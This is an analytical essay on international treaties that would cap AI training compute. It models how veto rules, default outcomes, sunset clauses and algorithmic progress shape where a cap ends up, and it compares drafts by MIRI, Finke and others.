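A third treaty might cut the cap to 24, a tenth of the present compute, if the council failed to agree. This rule could raise the cap, even though drafters might think of it as a precaution. A finds 24 much too low and would accept anything up to 26.4 to avoid it, so if C proposes, the cap rises to 26.4, about 25 times the present compute. With an automatic cut to 23.4, C could obtain 27, its own ideal. The cut is harmless to A only if A makes the proposal, which results in a cap of 25.2.

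Finally, suppose the cap rises to 25.5, about three times the present compute, unless the council decides otherwise. This cap is inside the core, the range from A's ideal to C's, so no other cap can win all three votes, and the increase takes effect although A never agreed to it. If the clause applied every year, the cap would rise to 26, 26.5 and 27 in the same way. All three would prefer a lower cap only when the next step would take it to 27.5.

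| If the council reaches no decision | Caps all three accept | Result if A proposes | Result if B proposes | Result if C proposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap stays at 25 | 25 to 25.4 | 25.2 | 25.4 | 25.4 |
| Cap lapses and training reaches 28 | 26 to 28 | 26 | 26 | 27 |
| Cap falls to 24 | 24 to 26.4 | 25.2 | 26 | 26.4 |
| Cap rises to 25.5 | 25.5 only | 25.5 | 25.5 | 25.5 |

The same three vetoes hold the cap near 25 under one treaty, prevent its renewal under another and let it rise in steps under a third. The number of veto holders on a proposed council is therefore little help in predicting whether a pause would last, unless one also knows the reversion point. For someone who wants the lowest cap, the best clause here is the one that keeps the cap where it is. No other clause produces a lower cap, whoever proposes, and only the automatic cut produces one as low, if A is the setter.

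The right to propose matters most when the reversion is unpopular. If the cap continues, C's best result allows about 1.6 times as much compute as A's. The ratio is ten if the cap lapses and about sixteen if it falls to 24. If the cap rises automatically to 25.5, the right to propose makes no difference.

### Offers that members cannot judge

These results assume that the proposer knows exactly what the others will accept. If C faced an automatic cut to 24 and asked for 26.5 instead of 26.4, A would refuse, and C would be left with 24, the outcome it likes least. A proposer unsure of A's limit would ask for less. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020) considers an unsure proposer who can offer a menu of options. Under some conditions, the proposer does best to offer everything between the reversion point and its own ideal, and the veto holder then often gets the outcome it most prefers. In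 that case, C would let A choose any cap from 24 to 27, and A would choose 25.2.

The voter may also know too little. A government without its own technical experts might be unable to tell whether a proposed cap, with its annexes on testing and inspection, was good for it. It would have to ask why the proposer had picked that package from all the possible ones. Ali, Mihm and Siga (2026) model this suspicion in *The Cherry-Picking Trap*. In one example, the proposer chooses among eight policies, and the voter has a one-in-four chance of being able to evaluate the one on offer. The proposer offers something that benefits both sides about 84% of the time, but the voter accepts only about 34% of offers.

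Ali and colleagues illustrate the problem with the US Senate's rejection of the Treaty of Versailles in 1919. Woodrow Wilson had negotiated the treaty without consulting the Senate, and critics suspected that its mutual-defence clause was meant to move power from Congress to the president. In the model, both sides can gain if the voter is more likely to be informed, mainly because more good proposals then pass. An AI council might benefit in a similar way if all its members had access to the same technical staff. Without that, distrust would make the reversion point apply more often than the ranges in the table suggest, which would prolong a pause if the cap continued by default and end it if the cap lapsed.

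### The legal default and the practical one

A treaty fixes a legal reversion point, but members vote according to what they expect to happen. If the treaty kept the cap at 25 but everyone expected C to withdraw or ignore it after another failed meeting, the practical reversion point might be 28. Conversely, a cap might lapse when developers had only enough chips to reach 25.6. The practical reversion point would then lie between A's ideal and C's, so the council could not agree on any alternative, and training would rise to 25.6 and stay there until more chips arrived.

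Even a small risk of collapse can change the result. Suppose the legal default is 25, but members see a 10% chance that deadlock will destroy the agreement and lead to 28. Suppose each member's loss is proportional to its distance from its ideal. A's expected distance if talks fail is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 2.8 = 0.46, so it accepts caps up to 25.66. That is about 4.6 times present compute, compared with 2.5 times when A trusts the treaty to hold. C, which has less to fear from a collapse, now refuses anything below 25.1. C would therefore gain from appearing ready to leave, even if it was not.

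C might also know more than the others about what would happen without an agreement, for example if the largest developers were based there. Banks (1990), in *Monopoly Agenda Control and Asymmetric Information*, extends the agenda-setter model to a case in which only the setter knows the reversion point, so voters have to treat the offer as evidence of what will happen if they refuse. Suppose the cap is about to lapse and C's companies could reach only 26.5. If C persuaded A and B that the figure was 28, they would accept a cap of 27 to avoid it, although both would have been better off with no agreement. The Oregon voters who overlooked state aid were in a similar position. Independent estimates of chip stocks and planned data centres would make such a bluff harder, so members would need them before a vote as well as afterwards, to check compliance.

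### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause makes a rule expire on a set date unless the parties renew it. In an AI treaty, it could apply to the cap itself, which would make unrestricted training the reversion point, or only to an increase in the cap, which would make the old cap the reversion point.

A temporary increase can win votes that a permanent one would lose. In *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*, Dziuda and Loeper (2010) study negotiators whose preferences change over time and whose latest agreement stays in force until they replace it. In their example, fiscal conservatives favour extra spending during a recession but vote against it because they expect others to block a later return to lower spending. Each side votes partly on the proposal's current merits and partly to secure a better starting point for later negotiations. Dziuda and Loeper (2016) show that this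 can produce complete gridlock even between parties with very similar preferences, if they care enough about the future. In the 2010 version, they also find that requiring larger majorities makes the problem worse, because each member becomes more guarded.

On the council of three, suppose good safety results have raised A's ideal to 25.3 for this year, and the others propose raising the cap from 25 to 25.4. The cap would be 0.1 from A's ideal instead of 0.3, a gain of 0.2. But if A's ideal dropped to 25 next year, the cap would be 0.4 too high, and B and C would veto a reduction. If A's ideal stayed at 25.3, the council could adopt the increase next year anyway. If A weighs the two years equally, it votes yes only if it thinks the chance of such a drop is below one half. If the increase expires after a year and the cap returns to 25, A can vote yes whatever it expects.

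Dziuda and Loeper find that a fixed default of this sort generally improves the members' overall welfare. Romer and Rosenthal seem to reach the opposite conclusion about the sunset bills before Congress in the 1970s, which would have required federal agencies to justify their programmes' budgets from zero every five years. They warned that the bills might make agencies more powerful, because legislators who could not accept having no programme would approve whatever the agency asked for.

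The difference comes partly from the assumptions. Dziuda and Loeper's basic model has only two alternatives, so no proposer can choose an extreme one. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the proposer can choose from a whole range, and almost everyone wants to avoid a budget of zero. By this standard, an increase that reverts to 25 when it expires is much safer than a cap that expires altogether. A can accept a return to 25, but if the cap lapses, A has to accept at least 26.

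### Who gains from delay

The member that dislikes the reversion least is under the least pressure to reach a deal. If the cap continues, that member is A, which is only 0.2 from its ideal while C is 2 away. If the cap is about to lapse and training would reach 28, C is 1 away and A is 2.8 away, so A needs a deal more urgently than C. If the cap rises automatically to 25.5, B and C get the increase by letting the date pass. If the cap is automatically cut to 24, A is again the closest, at 1.2, but it would be worse off than it is now, so it too has a reason to settle in time.

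A deadline may also lead opponents to agree without any concession. All 42 Oregon districts that lost their first vote in 1971 eventually passed a budget, 25 of them on the second vote. Nineteen had proposed the same amount again or slightly more, and only ten had cut it by more than 2%. Ladha and colleagues suggest that more supporters turned out for later votes and that some opponents changed their minds as closure approached. A state that expected a deadline to change other states' minds in the same way would have little reason to compromise early.

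Review conferences put less pressure on members. If a treaty requires members to reconsider the cap every two years but keeps it at 25 when they disagree, the range of possible agreements is still 25 to 25.4. The conferences could still help, because A would no longer have to get the treaty reopened and members would have a regular time to look at new safety evidence. But A could attend every conference, defer the decision to the next one, and lose almost nothing. If the cap lapsed whenever a conference failed, the review would act as a sunset clause, and C would have the stronger reason to stall.

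Members facing a lapse may try to gain time with a temporary extension. Suppose the cap of 25 is about to expire and A proposes to keep it for one more year. If C considers only that year, it refuses, because 25 is 2 from its ideal and the uncontrolled 28 is only 1 away. If C is confident that the extra year will produce a lasting cap of 27, it expects to lose 2 in the first year and nothing afterwards, whereas it would lose 1 every year after a lapse. The extension therefore leaves C better off overall from the third year. A, however, loses only 0.2 in each year of extension and would readily ask for another. A second extension would delay C's gain until the fifth year, so C might refuse even the first if it expected a series of them.

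## Vetoes and defaults in proposed AI agreements

Several researchers and campaigners have drafted agreements that would cap training compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) places such international proposals at the conceptual or early negotiation stage, and none is in force. Their drafters have focused mostly on limits and inspections. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals. Four name a compute threshold, and the other four deal with verification and leave the threshold open. The strict limits in the first four range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

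The starting cap affects what a council could later agree to. In the council of three, starting with a cap of 24 could lead to a higher final cap than starting with 25, for the same reason that an automatic cut to 24 could raise the cap. A first cap of 27 would be inside the core, so it would not change.

### A council of two

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), present a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want a halt that lasts until superintelligence can be built safely, potentially for decades. Their treaty bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a level that between 50 and 100 models had passed by mid-2025.

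An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, governs the agreement. Under Article III, all its "proactive" decisions require consensus, and a proposal that fails changes nothing. Either country can therefore veto an increase in the cap, and the reversion point is the cap in force.

A technical body proposes changes to the thresholds, and each council member can veto its decisions. The council can amend the treaty without the technical body, so that body is not a third veto holder. Other parties may recommend amendments and attend some debates by invitation, but they have no vote. The draft treats a new threshold as a technical change, not an amendment, so governments might not need to ratify each one. That would keep bodies such as the US Senate from gaining a veto.

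The technical body's Director-General can change a threshold immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. If the Director-General cut the cap from 24 to 23.5 after an alarming test result, a state that favoured the cut would have to persuade the other before the month ran out, because the cap would otherwise return to 24. This default matters more as better algorithms allow more capable models under the same cap.

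Article IV adds a second set of vetoes. Any run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either side may refuse. If one state's inspectors refused every request, no one could start a run above 10^22 FLOP, a hundredth of the formal cap. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips can complete a 10^22 FLOP run in about a week. Either state can thus lower the effective cap alone, although both must agree to raise the formal one. Fear of retaliation would probably restrain them, but the state that cared less about medium-sized models would have more bargaining power. A developer in a third country would need approval from both states even though its own government had no say in the decision.

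For some activities, the default is permission. The technical body may authorise exceptions for uses such as medical technology, even above 10^24 FLOP, and an exception stands unless a council member vetoes it. A state that opposed an exception would have to object openly, whereas it can block a higher cap by withholding agreement.

The council must also agree unanimously to a challenge inspection, a visit to a site suspected of a violation, so the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory. The rule that protects the cap from relaxation could therefore also protect a violator. Scher and colleagues partly compensate by having both states run their own intelligence-based checks. They also let any party take "protective actions", which can extend to military strikes and which the council reviews afterwards.

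Scher and colleagues expect that other powerful states may join the council, but they note that the agreement is most flexible when few parties must consent to a change. If members' ideal points were independent draws from the same range, a third member's would have a two-in-three chance of not falling between the first two, but only a one-in-three chance of being the most cautious and so making increases harder. Both founders would have to consent to enlarging the council, so they could turn away a state likely to deadlock them, unless they needed its participation enough that it could insist on a seat.

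An earlier online version, *Article III* on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, instead let a majority of those present and voting decide if members could not reach consensus within 24 hours. On a council of two, this rule would differ from unanimity only if one member stayed away or abstained, but on a larger council it would remove every individual veto. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published in May, keeps unanimous consensus.

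The treaty has no end date. The council holds a review conference every three years and invites all parties, but only the council can adopt amendments. A state may withdraw on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Before leaving, it must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment, and it remains exposed to protective actions afterwards.

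These terms would keep the practical reversion point close to the legal one, since a member that had to give up its chips could not credibly threaten to leave and train freely. A superpower might not comply, however, and Scher and colleagues concede that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They mention stronger measures, such as chips that stop working unless several states keep renewing their licences.

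### A five-year term

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) argues that earlier proposals paid little attention to how a limit would end. He assumes that NATO's 32 members and China sign an agreement with a compute limit. He recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation proposes conditions for raising the limit. The parties must then agree to those conditions. If they cannot, they may agree to extend the agreement for two years "or terminate it".

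If the 33 governments agree on nothing, the limit probably lapses, because Finke writes that the agreement "should end after 5 years". Any one of them could then bring back unrestricted training by refusing both the conditions and the extension. The phrase "or terminate it" might instead mean that termination also needs agreement, in which case the proposal has no rule for a deadlock.

Under this default, each additional veto can only make the limit less likely to survive, whereas it can only help preserve a cap that continues by default. If each of 33 governments independently had a 95% chance of accepting the conditions, the chance that all of them would accept would be about 18%. For five governments, it would be about 77%. The true odds might be better, because real governments influence one another and fear of a lapse would push them towards a deal. Finke offers a variant that requires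 agreement from only a chosen subset of signatories. Reducing the number of vetoes would make his limit more durable, but it would make Scher and colleagues' cap easier to raise.

A two-year extension would also require an ambitious member to give up a lot. In the council of three, C would be better off overall only from the fifth year, even if it were sure that the extension would lead to a lasting cap of 27.

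Finke warns that developers who expected the agreement to end could spend the five years preparing to expand, which would raise the level that training would reach after a lapse. This could also make a deal easier, because a member such as C would accept a lower cap to avoid a larger overshoot. A state that wanted no limit would have no such reason to compromise.

Once the parties have adopted conditions, the default changes again, and the limit rises when the new organisation determines that a condition holds. A state that found the organisation too lax or too strict could not overrule it alone, but could withdraw on four months' notice, citing extraordinary events. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken about that long, and signatories would need time to respond if an outsider started building one. This notice period would be fairly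 short, at the 28th percentile among 86 international agreements in an earlier study.

Finke also surveyed the termination clauses of earlier arms-control and environmental treaties, including the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement. None set criteria for ending the treaty once its purpose was achieved. The clauses mainly dealt with states that wanted to leave before then. START, for example, had a 15-year term with a possible five-year extension. Time limits therefore have precedents, but a cap that ends when scientists judge AI safe would be new, at least among the treaties he examined. If a treaty has no rule for ending it, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties still allows the parties to end it if all of them consent, which gives each of them a veto over ending it collectively.

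### Other designs

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that gives the main decisions to AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models. The institutes would set and revise a compute threshold and judge the models above it. Under the paper's recommendations, the institutes "should be convinced" that a model poses no unacceptable risk, and states should pause development if the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable. The first recommendation implies that development would stop if the institutes were unsure or disagreed, while the second implies that it would continue.

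Their recommendations include no voting rule for the institutes, so the number of veto holders is also undecided. They list institutes in seven jurisdictions, and China, whose participation they consider essential, had several bodies with similar functions. If all of them had to approve a model, there would be at least eight vetoes. But an institute might get deep access only to models developed in its own jurisdiction, and the others might have to accept its results. Each model would then face a single veto, held by the institute most exposed to pressure from the developer's government.

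*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a temporary halt above a compute threshold, which an expert panel would meet regularly to revise. It suggests changing the threshold, normally by lowering it, when a model matches earlier performance with less compute. It cites the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission update thresholds without full approval from the European Parliament. This makes a threshold easier to raise or lower.

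*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a ban above an agreed compute threshold. According to Scholefield and colleagues, the parties would meet at least once a year to review the threshold. The cap's durability would depend on how many states had to agree to a change. *A Narrow Path*, which Miotti wrote with three others in 2024, calls for a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models. If such a moratorium expired by default, one reluctant state could block its renewal, even if the models were still dangerous.

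Other designs reserve the largest training runs for a joint international laboratory. Scholefield and colleagues describe one proposal for a Multinational AGI Consortium that alone could train above 10^24 FLOP. Another, by Tolga Bilge, would reserve runs above 10^23 FLOP for a joint laboratory and ban everyone from exceeding 2.5 × 10^25. Scale-up would depend on whoever governed the laboratory. A state with a veto over the general cap but not over the laboratory could block its competitors' progress but could not stop the frontier from advancing.

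Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, also favours a joint project, led by the United States and its allies. Before that project begins, he envisages national regulators approving each frontier run in advance, and only if they are satisfied that the risk is low. Each regulator could veto only runs by developers in its own country, so the most permissive regulator would determine the largest run in the world, whereas under unanimity the most cautious state does. To address this, Belfield proposes an international agency that certifies national regimes, with advanced chips going only to countries that pass.

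In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (September 2026), Landemore proposed a citizens' assembly that would be representative of humanity and independent of both laboratories and governments. If the assembly decided a single cap by simple majority, it would act like its median member. It would be one more veto holder if governments also had to approve its decisions.

| Design | Decision | Who must agree | If they do not agree |
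|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Raise the cap | United States and China | Cap stays |
| Scher and colleagues | Keep an emergency change after 30 days | United States and China | Old cap returns |
| Scher and colleagues | Start a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Inspectors from both states | No run |
| Finke | Adopt lifting conditions | All signatories, or a chosen subset | Two-year extension if agreed; otherwise the limit probably lapses |
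| Finke | Certify that the conditions hold | New organisation | Limit stays |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Let a model above the threshold proceed | AI safety institutes, number unspecified | Unclear |
| Belfield | Start a frontier run | Developer's national regulator | No run |

### Who certifies that a condition holds

The 2025 open letter on superintelligence asked for "broad scientific consensus" before the ban was lifted. Scher and colleagues suggest similar conditions, including an established consensus that alignment methods work, a research field with years of success, strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored development project. These conditions are not in the articles of their treaty, so the council could raise the cap before they were met or refuse to raise it afterwards.

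If a treaty did include such a condition, its effect would depend on whether certification was necessary or sufficient for an increase. If the council could raise the cap only after a scientific panel had approved, the panel would be a third veto holder, and it would make increases harder only if it was more cautious than both states. If the panel's approval raised the cap automatically, as in Finke's second phase, it would replace the states' vetoes.

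A panel's voting rule would also affect how easily the cap could be raised. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. If a treaty had required nine in ten researchers to put that chance below 10%, only 62% would have done so, and any group larger than a tenth of the profession could have blocked an increase indefinitely. Whoever chose the researchers would have much of the power over the cap.

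More specific conditions leave less room for judgment, but somebody still has to choose the test. Finke describes a system that testers attacked for a total of 3,000 hours, in which no one broke its safeguards in all ten test cases. When its developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. The system would have counted as robust under a treaty that specified the first test, but not under one that specified the second.

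Some conditions would give vetoes to parties the drafters never intended to include. Finke points out that if lifting the limit depended on an absence of AI incidents, anyone who wanted to keep it could cause one. One database recorded 370 incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. If lifting the limit required a global AI project with a particular state as a member, that state could keep the limit in force by refusing to join.

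### How hard a halt should be to lift

Scher and colleagues regard their consensus rule as protection against short-term pressure to relax the thresholds. They argue that nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous or how long alignment will take to solve. They write that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short. On this view, ending a cap too soon could lead to an irreversible catastrophe, while keeping it too long only delays benefits.

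Finke accepts that the risks could include extinction, but he worries that an agreement with no condition for lifting its limit might continue after researchers had dealt with the dangers, and that some actors might spend heavily to keep it in place. He also thinks companies would try to satisfy any condition on paper, whether or not they had reduced the risk.

Finke disagrees with Scher and colleagues partly about what states would sign and obey. Finke argues that governments will want a plausible way out because their assessments of AI may change quickly, and that a state without one is more likely to break the agreement. He assumes that signatories cannot switch off one another's chips, so concern for their reputations is their main reason to comply. Scher and colleagues rely on monitored chips and the threat of force, which would make a long deadlock easier to sustain. If those measures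 failed, a veto over the cap would give a cautious state little protection against a rival that had decided to leave.

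## Why a fixed compute limit does not fix capability

A compute cap limits the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, but the council's members care about what the model can do. Algorithms and training data keep improving, so the best model a developer can train under a legal cap of 10^25 FLOP also improves. For this reason, Finke accepts that a limit on compute will not pause AI development.

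### Measuring algorithmic progress

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how fast the compute needed to reach a given capability falls. A model's effective compute is the compute it would have needed with the methods of some starting date. If methods become six times as efficient in a year, a run of 10^25 FLOP produces the model that would have taken 6 × 10^25 FLOP a year earlier. On the council's scale, that model's effective compute is 25.78, because log10 6 ≈ 0.78.

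*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a central estimate that the training compute needed to reach a given capability score fell about sixfold a year. The paper combines 1,324 test scores from 179 models into a single capability score for each model, and relates that score to training compute by the equation C = k ln F + b, where C is the capability score, F is training compute, k is the gain from extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods. Comparing models of different sizes within families that share the same algorithms and data gave an average k of 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

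Overall frontier capability rose by 0.55 points a year, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. On these figures, a little over half of that growth would have continued with compute frozen, so developers could still have made a jump of that size in about two years.

The estimate is rough. Ho and colleagues could calculate k from only three families, all of them Meta's LLaMA models. These imply yearly gains of four, five and twenty times, and the full range runs from no gain to a fiftyfold gain. Scher and colleagues used an older threefold figure that Ho and others published in 2024.

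Recent disclosures suggest that progress has not slowed. Kaplan (2026), the chief science officer of Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithms had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP, the level it had called a starting point for regulation when it backed California's AI safety law, SB 53. Since June it has recommended 10^25, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

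In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure really bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. Nesov guessed that matching Claude Fable 5.0, one of Anthropic's strongest models, would still take about 10^26 FLOP with the newest methods. If so, a cap of 10^25 FLOP would rule out such a model today, but sixfold annual progress would close the gap in 1.3 years.

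The rate may also be rising. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic is developing its systems about twice as fast as a year ago. That figure comes from the evaluation group METR, and outsiders cannot easily check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible readings.

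### A cap that drifts through the core

Suppose the ideal points of A, B and C (25.2, 26 and 27) refer to effective compute, measured relative to the methods available when the treaty takes effect. The legal cap stays at 25. With sixfold progress a year, its effective value after t years is 25 + 0.78t.

| Effective value of a legal cap of 25 | Time at sixfold a year | Time at threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
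| 25.2 (A's ideal) | 3 months | 5 months |
| 26 (B's ideal) | 1.3 years | 2.1 years |
| 27 (C's ideal) | 2.6 years | 4.2 years |

For the first three months, all three members want a higher cap. The effective cap then enters the core and stays there for 2.3 years, or 3.8 years if it grows threefold a year. During that time, A blocks any increase in the legal cap and C blocks any reduction. B starts to favor a lower cap when the effective cap passes 26, but this changes nothing because A and C still have vetoes. All three want a lower cap only once the effective cap passes 27. By then, the treaty permits a hundred times as much effective compute as it did at the start, without any breach or amendment.

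C then limits reductions the way A limited increases. If the council meets when the effective cap is 27.4, C accepts anything down to 26.6. If C makes the proposal, it offers 27, and the council must cut the legal cap to a sixth of its previous level every year to keep the effective cap there. Without algorithmic progress, deadlock would have held the effective cap near the ideal of the council's most cautious member, but steady progress moves it near the ideal of the most ambitious one.

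Adding cautious members would not help, because E, whose ideal is 24.5, could veto increases but could not make C accept a reduction. A new member whose ideal is 28 would prolong the deadlock by 1.3 years. Under majority rule, the council would probably have raised the cap to 26 at the outset, but A and B could start cutting the legal cap once its effective value passed 26. Compared with majority rule, unanimity therefore gives a lower limit for the first 1.3 years and a higher one after that.

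Political scientists call this kind of change policy drift. Jacob Hacker applied the idea in 2004 to American social programmes that protected people less as jobs and families changed, although the laws stayed much the same. Opponents who lacked the votes to repeal a programme could often still block updates to it. In a simpler case, Congress left the federal minimum wage at $3.35 an hour from 1981 to 1990, while inflation cut its value by about a third.

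Steven Callander and Keith Krehbiel added drift to a model of legislative gridlock in *Gridlock and Delegation in a Changing World* (2014). In their model, a law's effects change after it passes, and supermajority rules can prevent legislators from correcting them. They argue that legislators who foresee this have a reason to delegate to an agency that can adjust the rule. Algorithmic progress differs from many of the shocks that legislatures face because everyone can predict its direction. A and C would both know which of them a deadlock would favour when they signed.

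C might even sign because of drift. If the alternative is uncontrolled training at 28, C starts 1 away from its ideal without a treaty and gets further away as algorithms improve. If the drafters protected the cap against drift, holding effective compute at 25, C would stay 2 away indefinitely and would refuse to sign. C would accept a fixed legal cap of 25, because its distance would fall from 2 to zero over 2.6 years, an average of 1, and it could keep the cap near its ideal afterwards.

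### Lowering the cap automatically

If C could be persuaded to accept it, the simplest protection would be a legal cap that fell to a sixth of its value each year unless the members agreed otherwise. If the estimate of progress was right, the effective cap would stay at 25.

An overestimate of the rate of progress would be easier to correct than an underestimate. If progress was threefold a year, the effective cap would halve every year. After one year it would be 24.7, and all three members would vote to raise it. If progress was twentyfold, the effective cap would more than triple every year and enter the core within five months. C could then veto any faster reduction. Drafters who wanted the cap to hold should therefore assume a high rate. This advice would fail if E had a veto, because 24.7 would already lie inside the core and E could block the increase.

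A falling cap eventually becomes hard to enforce. If Scher and colleagues' limit of 10^24 FLOP were cut sixfold each year, it would drop to 10^22 after 2.6 years. Their treaty lets people keep sixteen H100 chips outside monitored facilities, which is enough for a training run of that size. They warn that, if progress continues, ordinary consumer computers will eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor them.

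Drafters could instead require unanimity to raise the cap and a majority to lower it. A and B could then bring the effective cap down whenever it rose above 26, and A would keep its veto over increases. C would have less reason to sign than under full unanimity, though 26 is no further from its ideal than uncontrolled training at 28.

Emergency powers that lapse without consent do little against steady drift. If the head of MIRI's technical body cut the cap for 30 days and C refused to extend the cut, the old cap would return and allow about 16% more effective compute than before. Such powers work better against sudden jumps, but they only delay the effect. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. A similar discovery would move the effective cap from 25 to 25.86 at once, well past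 A's ideal, and C would have no reason to make an emergency cut permanent.

### Restricting research

Scher and colleagues would slow the drift by banning research that advances general AI capabilities. If a ban reduced progress from sixfold to 1.5-fold a year, the effective cap would take about 11 years to reach 27. They expect enforcement to be feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Governments would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence, and inspectors would check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods.

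If the council deadlocked, a new method would stay illegal under a list of approved methods and legal under a list of forbidden ones. Adding a method to either list would require every member's agreement, so A could block its approval and C could block a ban.

If AI systems do research themselves, the number of skilled people would be a poorer guide to how hard enforcement is. AI has already begun to automate more of its own development, according to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once a model can substantially automate this work, governments must control how people run existing models as well as how they train new ones. Their treaty focuses on training, and they write that controls on running models would be more invasive.

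### Limiting capability directly

Better algorithms would not weaken a limit on capability, so a deadlock would keep capability, which is what members care about, under the same limit. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Under his proposal, laboratories would not cross a limit until they had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

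Kaplan objected that the loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from feedback on its attempts at tasks. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 also had similar losses but scored 127 and 149. Under a limit on loss, developers could put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. The capability allowed under the limit would then rise, much as it does under a compute cap.

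Anthropic would instead combine tests of finished models with measures of their ability to evade monitoring and of AI's share in AI development. This covers more of what matters, but it gives a council three issues to disagree about. The tests also go out of date. Ho and colleagues note that most benchmarks stop distinguishing between models within months or years, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. If replacing an outdated test required unanimity, C could block a stricter one and A could block a more lenient one, and the limit would become meaningless even though its text had not changed.

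### Whether a compute cap slows research too

Algorithmic research needs compute for experiments, so a cap might slow the algorithmic progress that undermines the cap. The sixfold estimate may not hold under a cap, because it comes from years in which training runs were growing quickly, and some methods help more at larger scales.

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an invented example of a method that makes training only 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP but four times as efficient at 10^25. If training runs were frozen in size, new methods would not gain this extra efficiency from scale.

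Davidson nevertheless thinks the effect is small, because companies probably measure progress over a few months, during which compute grows little. In his illustration, holding compute fixed lowers the yearly gain from about threefold to 2.5-fold. At that rate, the effective cap would reach 27 in five years instead of 4.2. His numbers are made up, and he asks companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

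Some engineering work would not erode a cap. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes the effort needed to keep ever faster chips fully occupied, which outsiders tend to mistake for growth in compute. Under a cap on total operations, this work would make a training run finish sooner but would not allow a more capable model.

A cap on each run also leaves a developer free to make as many smaller runs as its chips allow. Chips that would have trained one very large model could test thousands of new methods instead, so the cap might speed up algorithmic research. To prevent this, *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes restricting all the compute that companies use to improve capabilities, and counting doubtful cases as capabilities work.

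Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an example in which a company cuts the share of its compute that goes to capabilities research from 66% to 20%. They argue that thorough auditing could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. If the company's total compute stayed the same, its research compute would fall by 70%. But with 3.3 times as many chips, it would have as much research compute as before the cut. A council that had fixed the share at 20% would then need C's consent to lower it.

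## Repeated decisions and the size of each step

So far the council of three has voted only once. If it meets every year, C always proposes, and each approved cap becomes the next status quo, the cap rises once, to 25.4. It can go higher only if A's preferences change.

Suppose that safety evidence accumulates and every ideal point rises by 0.3 a year, so that each member's ideal level of compute doubles annually. Suppose also that the council measures the cap in effective compute, so that better algorithms do not raise it between votes. In the second year A's ideal is 25.5, which is 0.1 above the cap, and A accepts anything up to 25.6. In the third year its ideal is 25.8 and it accepts 26.0, and in the fourth its ideal is 26.1 and it accepts 26.2. The steps alternate between 0.4 and 0.2 because a large step leaves the cap closer to A's next ideal, so A has less to gain from raising it again.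 On average the cap rises by 0.3 a year, as fast as A's ideal.

If A's ideal rose by 0.1 a year instead of 0.3, the cap would not move in the second and third years, while A's ideal caught up with it. After that, the cap would rise by 0.1 a year on average.

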